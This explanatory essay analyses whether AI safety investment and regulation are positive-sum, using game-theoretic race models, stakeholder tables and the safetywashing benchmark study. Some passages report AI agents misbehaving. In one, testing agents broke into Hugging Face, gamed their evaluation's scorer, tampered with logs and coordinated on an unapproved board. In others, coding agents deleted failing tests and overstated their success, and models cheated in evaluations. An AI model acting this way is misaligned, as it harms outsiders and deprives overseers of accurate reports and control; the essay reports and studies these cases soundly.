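# Is Investment in AI Safety and Regulation Positive-Sum, and Where Do Safety and Capability Gains Diverge?

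## What "positive-sum" means for safety spending

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Developers spend on it when they test a model before release, pay researchers to find out why it misbehaves, or delay a product to fix a fault. Governments increase this spending when they require such steps by regulation. This uses money, staff and time that developers could have used to make their systems more capable or release them sooner.

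A common argument for spending on AI safety is that everyone gains when a disaster becomes less likely, because one would hurt the company that caused it, its rivals, its customers and the public. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a version of this argument in 2019, using airlines as its example. It said that appropriate regulation reduces corner-cutting on safety, which can benefit the industry as well as its customers. People who make this argument often call safety "positive-sum", which can mean either that the total gain is positive or that nobody loses. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to fight a safety law, because the company could lose even if the total gain is positive.

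### A bigger total, or no losers

The term "positive-sum" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. An action or rule is positive-sum if the total gains to everyone affected exceed the total losses, and the difference is the net gain. Trade is usually positive-sum because buyer and seller each get something they value more than what they gave up. Poker is zero-sum because every chip one player wins is lost by another.

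A Pareto improvement is stricter, because it must make at least one party better off and none worse off. Suppose a law forces two developers to run a safety test that costs them 10 each, and the test spares the public 50 in expected harm (the size of the harm times the chance of it). The law is positive-sum, with a net gain of 30, but it leaves each developer 10 worse off. If the public paid each developer 10, the developers would break even and the public would still be 30 better off, so the law plus the payment would be a Pareto improvement.

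Economists often count a change as worthwhile if the winners *could* compensate the losers like this, whether or not they do. But a developer who expects no payment has a strong reason to lobby against the law. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the same problem between AI companies. When cooperation raises the total benefit but leaves one company worse off, the companies are more likely to cooperate if they can bargain over how to share the gains.

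### Better than what, and for whom

No one can check the claim that safety spending is positive-sum without a baseline. The baseline might be no safety measure, a weaker measure, or a world in which one developer takes the measure and its rivals don't. An elaborate testing regime could easily do better than no testing but worse than a cheap test that catches most of the same faults.

The claim also needs to specify whose gains and losses count. It is easy to include developers and users but forget bystanders, other countries and people not yet born. Leaving a group out can reverse the answer. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, in which companies lose by undercutting one another while their customers benefit from the low prices. If only the companies counted, an agreement to keep prices up would be a Pareto improvement. Antitrust law forbids such agreements because they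 harm customers.

Other countries may have a similar complaint about safety rules. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), an Oxford paper, warns against requirements that would unduly limit the use of AI to reduce poverty or would perpetuate old inequities between countries. Who is counted also affects how much to spend. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the best level of safety spending is 1.8% of GDP if people care only about themselves, and 4% if they care about others as much as their foreign-aid budgets imply. Both figures depend heavily on the post's assumptions, but they assume the same danger, so the difference comes entirely from who is counted and how much weight they get.

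An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Askell and colleagues cite Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. Pedestrians can't put pressure on a carmaker by refusing to buy a car with bad brakes, as customers can. Askell and colleagues expect AI companies to spend too little on preventing harms of this kind, including harms to future generations, who cannot penalise a company today.

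### Safety and capability

Capability is how well an AI system can do tasks, regardless of who sets them or why. A model that can find flaws in software has that capability whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Safety is how unlikely a system is to cause serious harm at a given level of capability and use. If two chemistry assistants are equally capable and have the same users, the one that reliably refuses to help make nerve gas is safer. The definition holds capability fixed because otherwise the easiest way to score well on safety would be to build a useless system.

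*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple picture from Joe Carlsmith to relate safety and capability. A developer's *capability frontier* is the level of capability it has developed or deployed so far. Its *safety range* is the level it can develop or deploy safely. Development stays safe as long as the range stays ahead of the frontier. Safety research extends the range and ordinary AI research advances the frontier, so a developer can make real progress on safety every year and still end up in danger if its capabilities grow faster.

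Whether spending on safety helps or hurts capabilities, and vice versa, depends partly on whether the two are complements or substitutes. Two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. Good brakes and a fast car are complements, while two smoke alarms in the same room are substitutes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a pair of complements within safety. Tests that detect a dangerous system are worth little unless the developer can stop the system's release.

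Safety and capability can be complements too, since stronger models give safety researchers more realistic systems to study and may do some of the research themselves. The two also compete for the same staff and computing power, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect fierce rivalry between developers to pull most of that labour towards capability. But things that compete for resources can still be complements, just as bread and butter compete for the same grocery money even though each is worth more with the other.

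### Danger over time

Some measures change when a danger arrives or how long it lasts. Judging them requires the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe is just under 10% over ten years and about 40% over fifty.

A state risk grows for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of an asteroid collision, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. Switching on an AI system far stronger than any before it is a step risk. AI can also pose state risks, because the longer a dangerous system stays in service,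 the more damage its faults and its worst users can do.

This matters for any measure that works by delay. Waiting makes a step safer only if somebody uses the time to prepare for it, and people remain exposed to every other danger in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the point to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which might reduce many other risks. Delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined, and to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively low.

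### Two labs and one prize

An example with invented numbers shows how a measure can benefit everyone involved and still not happen. Two labs compete to be first with a new system. The winner earns a profit of 100, unless a catastrophe destroys it. Each lab can be careful or careless. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 90% if both are careful, 70% if only one is, and 50% if neither is. Labs that take equal care each have a 50% chance of winning, but a lone careless lab wins 80% of the time because it moves faster.

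A lab's expected payoff is the chance of survival times its chance of winning times 100. If only one lab is careless, its payoff is 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56, and its careful rival's is 0.7 × 0.2 × 100 = 14. The table lists Lab A's payoff first in each cell.

| | Lab B careful | Lab B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 45, 45 | 14, 56 |
| **Lab A careless** | 56, 14 | 25, 25 |

The combined payoff is highest, at 90, when both labs take care, and both prefer this to both cutting corners. If Lab B takes care, Lab A gets 56 by cutting corners and 45 by taking care. If Lab B cuts corners, Lab A gets 25 by cutting corners and 14 by taking care. Lab A therefore gains 11 by cutting corners, whatever Lab B does. Lab B faces the same payoffs, so both labs cut corners and get 25 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

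The same table shows how much the baseline matters:

| Change | Lab A | Lab B | Total | Pareto improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careless, then both careful | +20 | +20 | +40 | Yes |
| Both careless, then only Lab A careful | −11 | +31 | +20 | No |
| Only Lab A careful, then both careful | +31 | −11 | +20 | No |

All three changes are positive-sum for the labs. But a lab that becomes careful on its own loses 11 while its rival gains 31. A rule that binds every competitor benefits both labs if both were careless beforehand. If only Lab B was careless, it loses 11 under the rule and has a reason to fight it, even though the labs' combined total rises.

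If carelessness is deadlier, the chance of survival is still 90% with two careful labs, but it falls to 50% with one careless lab and 30% with two careless labs.

| | Lab B careful | Lab B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 45, 45 | 10, 40 |
| **Lab A careless** | 40, 10 | 15, 15 |

A lab with a careful rival now gets 40 by cutting corners, less than the 45 it gets by taking care, so mutual care can hold without outside enforcement. Mutual carelessness can also hold, because a lab that turned careful alone would drop from 15 to 10. The outcome depends on what each lab expects of the other. With these payoffs, care is the better choice for a lab that thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful, whereas in the milder game no amount of trust would have been enough. The labs' motives are the same in both games, but cutting corners now destroys too much of the prize. Mutual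 care becomes sustainable when survival with one careless lab falls below about 56%, because 80% of 56 is roughly 45, the payoff from mutual care.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) showed in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, that formal models of AI races between countries contain the same pair of outcomes. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would be one in which mutual restraint can hold.

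The two-lab example favors safety in one respect, because it assumes that careful labs give up only speed against a rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which safe play also earns less in every round. Two players who always play safe get a higher combined payoff than two who never do only if the risk of disaster from unsafe play exceeds about 13%. In the milder two-lab game, mutual care would leave the labs worse off than mutual carelessness if it reduced each lab's payoff by more than 20.

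The tables also leave out everyone except the labs. Suppose the public would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. In the milder game, a lab that cuts corners gains 11, reduces its rival's payoff by 31 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, which is an expected loss of 200 for the public. If care did cost each lab 25, moving from mutual carelessness to mutual care would leave each lab 5 worse off and the public 400 better off. Neither lab would want that change, despite the large net gain. The tables also omit the public's benefits from the new system, which would count against any measure that delayed it.

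Even for the labs, the stakes are oddly low, since a lab loses only its chance at the prize in a catastrophe, just as it would by losing the race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, drops that assumption. In its model, if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to make mutual restraint stable. The effect is even stronger in the milder two-lab game. If each lab lost more than 55 in a catastrophe on top of the prize, through lawsuits or because its own staff were among the victims, the extra 20 percentage points of risk from cutting corners would outweigh the 11 it gains, and each lab would take care whatever its rival did.

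## The argument that safety benefits everyone, and who might lose

The claim that AI safety benefits everyone rests on five premises:

1. Serious AI harm falls on many parties besides the developer.
2. Safety spending or safety rules can reduce that harm.
3. Developers left alone do too little about it, because they bear only part of it.
4. A rule that binds every competitor leaves their relative positions roughly intact.
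5. The harm avoided is worth more than the measures cost, including the cost of delay.

The first and third are central to the 2019 paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who proposed cooperation between companies as a remedy. Writing on AI safety as a global public good, including the 2025 Oxford paper, applies the same reasoning to countries. A public good is something people can enjoy without paying for it or using it up, like the light from a lighthouse. If one country pays for research that makes a worldwide catastrophe less likely, every other country is safer too, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

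Even if all five premises are true, somebody could still lose, because premise 5 compares only totals.

### Harm to outsiders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. Within four hours the agents had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Each agent had its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 of them used a message board that OpenAI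 had not approved.

Hugging Face had no say in how securely OpenAI ran its test, so the break-in is a clear example of an externality. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it on 16 November. Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state wants a court to order changes at the company (Newsday, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI answered that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

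The suit also bears on premise 3. If courts make developers pay for harm to outsiders, developers have more reason to prevent it and regulators have less reason to step in. But OpenAI's answer supports the case for a common rule, because if every lab has the problem, a lab that is the only one paying to fix it puts itself at a disadvantage.

Few people deny that AI can harm outsiders in this way, so the dispute over premise 1 is mostly about catastrophe. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warned that AI might be designing its own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) collects the reactions. Gary Marcus, an AI specialist, called the warning a "bait and switch" because the evidence came mainly from coding tools working under human oversight. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist,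 said that current language models lack the physical understanding that human-level AI would need. Neither objection applies to the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't require AI that improves itself. Someone who agrees with Marcus and LeCun could therefore accept premise 1 for hacking but reject spending meant to prevent human extinction.

### Would developers do enough by themselves?

Premise 2 requires somebody to know which precautions work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, concedes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so an early law could have created pointless paperwork while missing the worst risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results.

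Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Under Anthropic's proposal, an outside tester would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Steven Sinofsky, who led products at Microsoft for many years, disagrees. He argues in a July podcast that governments are rushing to regulate before they fully understand AI, and that existing laws may already deal with many of the risks (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, *Steven Sinofsky*, 2026).

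Premise 3 depends on how much of the harm falls on the developer that caused it. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) recalls a standard result from game theory that if the gain from cutting corners and the total harm are fixed, and the harm is spread across the industry, the temptation to cut corners grows with the number of competitors. Suppose cutting corners saves a developer 15 and causes 100 of harm. With five developers, each bears 20 of the harm it causes, so it takes care. With ten, each bears only 10, so it cuts corners. If half the harm falls on outsiders, developers in an industry of five also bear only 10 each and cut corners.

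There is an exception when a disaster would also destroy the developer's own prize, as in the deadlier two-lab game. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose profits would end permanently in a disaster. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone) is for both to race. When the risk is high enough, the only equilibrium involves restraint, even though neither firm cares about the public.

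A developer therefore has the most reason to act on its own initiative against a disaster that would ruin it. Premise 3 is strongest for harms like the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not put OpenAI out of business. Such harms are large enough to hurt other people but too small to bankrupt the company responsible.

### The possible losers

Premise 4 fails if a rule burdens some competitors far more than others or doesn't apply to all of them. Most parties could gain or lose, depending on how the rule works.

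| Party | Gains if | Loses if |
|---|---|---|
| Bystanders, such as Hugging Face | Precautions stop an accident at somebody else's lab | A delayed product would have helped them |
| Established developers | Rivals can no longer get ahead by cutting corners | Rules apply only to the strongest models |
| New entrants | Passing an official test wins over cautious customers | Testing costs a small company as much as a large one |
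| Open-weight developers | Tests show that their models are as safe as closed ones | Rules assume that a developer can withdraw a released model |
| Patients and other users | The products they use are safer | They wait longer for something that would have helped |
| Countries that comply | Their own developers have fewer accidents | Rivals overtake them and expose them to the same dangers |
| The leading lab | Rules slow its pursuers | Rules slow the leader more than its pursuers |

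Fixed costs are a greater burden on small entrants. If testing a model costs $5 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05% of its revenue on the test, while a company with revenue of $10 million spends half. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in startups, called bad government policy the number one threat to startups. A threshold like the one Anthropic proposes would exempt most small companies. An entrant above it would already have paid for a very large training run, so the test might be a minor expense by comparison.

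Thresholds help open-weight developers less. These developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run or modify the model. They can't take a published model back or see what people do with it. A rule that lets the government reverse a release, as Anthropic's would, works for a model that runs on its developer's servers but has almost no effect on one that thousands of people have downloaded. A cautious regulator might therefore forbid such releases. The loss would extend well beyond the developers because, as the newsletter Interconnects points out, products built on open models depend on those models continuing to improve.

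In July 2026 a group of companies that grew to 235 signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, against broad restrictions on open weights. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, they argued that closed models are "not inherently safe" because they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. This is a fair point, since a ban on open weights would improve safety only if the closed models people used instead were safer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a company that keeps its leading models closed.

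Patients could lose if rules delay a model that would have helped find a treatment. Amodei, who wants stricter rules for AI itself, worries about excessive caution in the fields that use it. A drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. Amodei expects AI to produce many more candidates, and better ones, and fears regulators won't be able to keep up. So the same person can accept premise 5 for frontier AI models and doubt it for drugs. The two cases differ in how much harm each month of checking prevents and how much benefit it postpones.

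Regulation can hurt even a leading lab, as it did Anthropic in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest frontier models without a licence. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Simple Model's *Turning Off AI Has Consequences*. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* reports that Anthropic said users could already reproduce the vulnerability behind the order in rival systems. If Anthropic was right, the order did a lot of harm to one lab and its customers and removed little danger. But because the order didn't apply to every lab, it is poor evidence against rules that do.

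### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Fudenberg and Koh cite two 2026 works, one by the writer Cory Doctorow and one by Horowitz, for the warning that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents (companies that already have a strong position in a market) and their rents (profits higher than competition would allow). Horowitz's concern is partly about open models, which he calls critical for security, innovation and competition in the podcast *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). He also discusses there what would happen if a handful of labs came to dominate AI.

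Others go further and say that the purpose of regulation is to protect established companies. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* traces some of the support for regulation to advocacy groups with funding from established corporations that benefit from weaker competition. According to Fudan University, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using talk of risk to suppress cheaper open-source rivals. The Fudan analysis also points out that Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown three days after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and soon after investors had valued it at $965 billion.

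Joe Lonsdale is a more awkward critic for Anthropic because he has invested in it. In September he warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly, a market that a few companies control (Open Magazine, *AI Safety or Market Control?*, 2026). As an investor, he would profit if those rules protected Anthropic from competition. But he also co-founded Palantir, which signed the July letter on open weights, so he has interests on both sides.

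People who ask for AI rules can be sincere and still support a rule that happens to shut out competitors. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) explains why he signed the July petition on slowing frontier AI. He believes that all the other signers he knows are sincere, and they probably are.

Another reply is that the opponents have interests too. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) makes this point about the technology leaders who spoke against a ban on open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run these models. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, from the investment firm Foundation Capital, supports the signers of the open-weights letter and makes a similar point. Most of the companies behind the letter buy AI models or build on them, so they want models to be cheap and plentiful.

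Anthropic can also point to a restriction that cost it money. In early 2026 it refused to drop contract terms that barred the US Department of Defense from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The government told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and labelled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic said these actions would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Fudan University treats the dispute as part of the company's brand-building. It may have been, but it was expensive. Refusing a customer's terms is also different from asking the government to regulate competitors.

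Both sides have mixed motives, so it is more useful to ask whether a newcomer as careful as the incumbents could still enter the market. It usually could under a safety test that applies only above a high threshold, provided the tester is independent and the government can't use its veto to reward friends. Anthropic's proposal includes safeguards against political favouritism for this reason. A pause is harder to defend, because it holds back careful newcomers along with everyone else. Analysts cited by Fudan University expect that a pause would raise barriers to entry and prolong Anthropic's advantage. A ban on open weights would protect closed developers the most, because it would remove all their open-weight competitors, however careful those were.

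A rule can protect incumbents and still be positive-sum. Part of the incumbents' extra profit comes from customers and entrants, which transfers money without changing the total. Weaker competition also causes a net loss through higher prices and fewer new products. The rule is still positive-sum if the harm it prevents exceeds that loss and its other costs combined.

### Do safety rules hand the lead to rivals?

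Accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, often argue that a country that regulates AI will lose to one that doesn't. Fudenberg and Koh list Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who have made versions of this argument. The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* page introduces Cowen's March 2026 essay, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", with the warning that governments may be tempted to put the brakes on AI but "our enemies won't". In a later essay, Cowen writes that "not much" could stop or greatly slow the advance of AI. The two positions are consistent if regulation mainly changes where AI advances and has little effect on how fast it advances worldwide.

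The US government has taken a similar view for most of the time since January 2025, when President Trump ordered the removal of barriers to AI development. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris the following month that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In December 2025 Trump tried to stop individual states from regulating AI, though by March 2026 he had accepted some regulation on matters of public concern, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. An executive order of 2 June 2026 acknowledged that frontier models pose national security risks but favoured voluntary partnerships over mandatory approval, Fudan University notes. Ten days later the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic, so the administration has been more willing to intervene than its stated preference suggests.

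In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) gives the fullest rebuttal of the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri calls this belief "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three false assumptions: that a lead gained through deregulation lasts, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that racing ahead makes a country more secure.

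Against the first assumption, Abiri points out that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. StationLM's *The a16z Show*, a summary of a February 2026 podcast episode with Andreessen, likewise mentions models only two to three months behind the US leaders at a fraction of the cost. A lead that short is hardly worth a permanent loss of safety, but it is also easy to lose. If the leader is three months ahead, a rule that slowed its developers by 5% would set them back a little over a month in two years, while a rule that held back their models for six months would delay them by twice their lead. Abiri's point is therefore a much stronger argument for testing than for long delays. It also assumes that a lead of a few months matters little, which would be wrong if the first country to automate AI research could then pull away from the rest.

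On the second assumption, Abiri says that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. As Abiri acknowledges, much of the research behind this claim is on environmental regulation, including a 2017 review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. A carmaker that loses a few months to an emissions standard can make up the sales later, but an AI developer may not be able to if arriving first is worth as much as accelerationists think.

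The third assumption is the most important for the claim that safety benefits everyone. Abiri argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, later spreads the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually leads countries to deploy systems they can't control. A country that deregulates is itself exposed to all of these dangers, including from its own companies, so California had a reason to object to OpenAI's security apart from any concern about China.

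That reason is strongest for harm that starts at home. If American rules stop American agents from breaking into American companies, the country gets most of the benefit whether or not China has similar rules. The reason is weaker for a catastrophe that could start in any country, because a country that complies alone bears the full burden of its precautions, shares the benefit with its rivals, and remains exposed to their mistakes. That country may risk its lead in adoption as well as in capability. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* describes the United States as betting on control of AI and China as betting on its spread. If the most widely used models shape how the world uses AI, a country that keeps its models closed for safety could lose that influence even if they are the best.

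## Safety work that also makes AI more capable

Some safety work pays for itself because it also makes developers' products better. A coding assistant that follows instructions, keeps passwords secret and admits when it has failed is both safer and easier to sell than one that doesn't. If all safety work were like this, companies would fund enough of it without any law.

Because some safety work also makes AI more capable, customers and regulators can't easily tell whether a company has made its models safer or only more capable. Work that makes AI more useful may also speed up the development of the dangerous systems that safety researchers fear.

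### Training on human feedback

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet. If a user typed a question, GPT-3 might answer it or might write more questions, because web pages contain plenty of both. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI taught it to do what users wanted. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

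1. Contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings.
3. The language model practised on more prompts, and the training strengthened whatever produced answers that the reward model scored highly.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a set of models it called InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. The reinforcement learning step used less than 2% as much computing as training GPT-3.

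Some of the gains were in safety. In tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only information from the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. But when prompted to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a model that follows its user's intentions better is also easier to misuse. They had let the model comply with harmful requests and left training it to refuse them for later.

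OpenAI gained a product that people would pay for, and its customers gained a more helpful and truthful assistant. Rivals also gained because OpenAI published the method, though they had to collect their own human feedback. Bystanders were better off if the user meant well, but possibly worse off if the user wanted to write convincing propaganda.

### Reliability, security and trust

Companies will pay more for an AI agent that they can leave alone with a long task. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In one session, an agent updating a set of software tests deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted them all. About 2% of sessions included severe cases of agents exaggerating their success, and about 2% included severe cases of agents evading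 checks on their work.

A developer that stops this behavior in its agents has a better product, and most of the benefit goes to the developer and its customers. Rivals benefit only if they learn how it was done. Commercial pressure should therefore produce a lot of this work, but that pressure is much weaker for faults that customers can't see. If an agent hides the fact that it deleted a test, the customer may be satisfied until the software breaks, and the developer may never hear about it.

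Customers will also give an agent more kinds of work if it is more secure. Agents that read emails or web pages are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text they read. Few companies would let an agent pay their invoices if any supplier could take it over by email. Protection against such attacks benefits the developer, its customers, and outsiders whom a hijacked agent might attack next. The benefit to outsiders is an externality.

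Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Suppose it reveals that a medical model has been diagnosing patients partly from the hospital's name printed on each scan. The developer can retrain the model to ignore the name, which makes it safer and more accurate at other hospitals. If the developer publishes the method and it works on other companies' models, rivals benefit for free, which makes the research a public good among the labs.

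Evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, can help developers in a similar way. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). A model may seem able to do a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. A developer that catches the cheating learns, before its customers do, that its model is less capable than it thought. The US standards agency, NIST, warns that the problem may grow if more capable models find new ways to cheat. All developers can learn from an evaluation if it is published, but otherwise it mostly helps the company that paid for it.

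Trust matters most to customers who can't judge a model for themselves. If a good safety record persuades a bank to switch developers, the new developer gains largely what the old one loses. If it persuades the bank to use AI for the first time, the market grows and rivals may eventually benefit too. Similarly, an accident at one company may make customers distrust every company's agents.

But customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. A company that improves its models' general ability could advertise the result as progress on safety, and customers might not know the difference.

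### How to measure a safety advance

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to check for the practice the title names, which is presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. They want researchers to aim for differential progress, which means improving safety more than the ordinary growth of capability would.

Suppose models that gain 10 points on capability tests usually gain 5 points on a certain safety test. If a new model gains 10 points on capability and 8 on safety, only the 3 safety points beyond the expected 5 count as differential progress. On a test where safety scores usually fall as capability rises, a more capable model makes differential progress if it keeps the same safety score.

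To find out which safety tests have scores that correlate with capability, Ren and colleagues first made a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because its scores were more spread out.

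They then reduced each row to a single number using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns that varies most across the models, called the first principal component. If B is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model *i* is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. Across 26 chat models, this component explained 70.8% of the variance in the scores, so a model that did well on one capability benchmark usually did well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B had a capability score of 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B had a score of −7.56.

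Finally, the study compared the models' capability scores with their results on each safety benchmark, after reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. With no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two tests rank five models identically except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. The correlation ranges from −100% for opposite orders to 100% for identical ones.

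Ren and colleagues counted anything under 40% as a low correlation. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
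| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good conversation, as graded by another model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
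| RMS calibration error | Being as confident as one's accuracy justifies | 20.1% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with general capability. TruthfulQA scores tracked capability about as strongly as scores on the two maths exams track each other. The safety benchmarks included QuALITY and GPQA because researchers have used them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks too hard for humans to judge. Using the amount of computing in training instead of the capability score gave similar results. A company could therefore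 raise its score on many "safety" tests just by spending more on a bigger model.

The negative result on WMDP is almost inevitable, because the benchmark treats dangerous knowledge as unsafe and more capable models tend to know more about everything. The negative result on sycophancy is more worrying, because there is no obvious reason why more capable models in 2024 were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

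Two measures of calibration can also differ widely in how closely they track accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error, which leaves accuracy out, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

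A benchmark's high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a particular piece of safety work is fake. If a new training method raises a model's TruthfulQA score without changing its capability, that is differential progress. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to forget to hold capability constant once a benchmark becomes popular. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on BBQ Disambiguated, one version of a bias test, as a measure of safety. That version had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and the test's creators had included it only for comparison. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would have one too.

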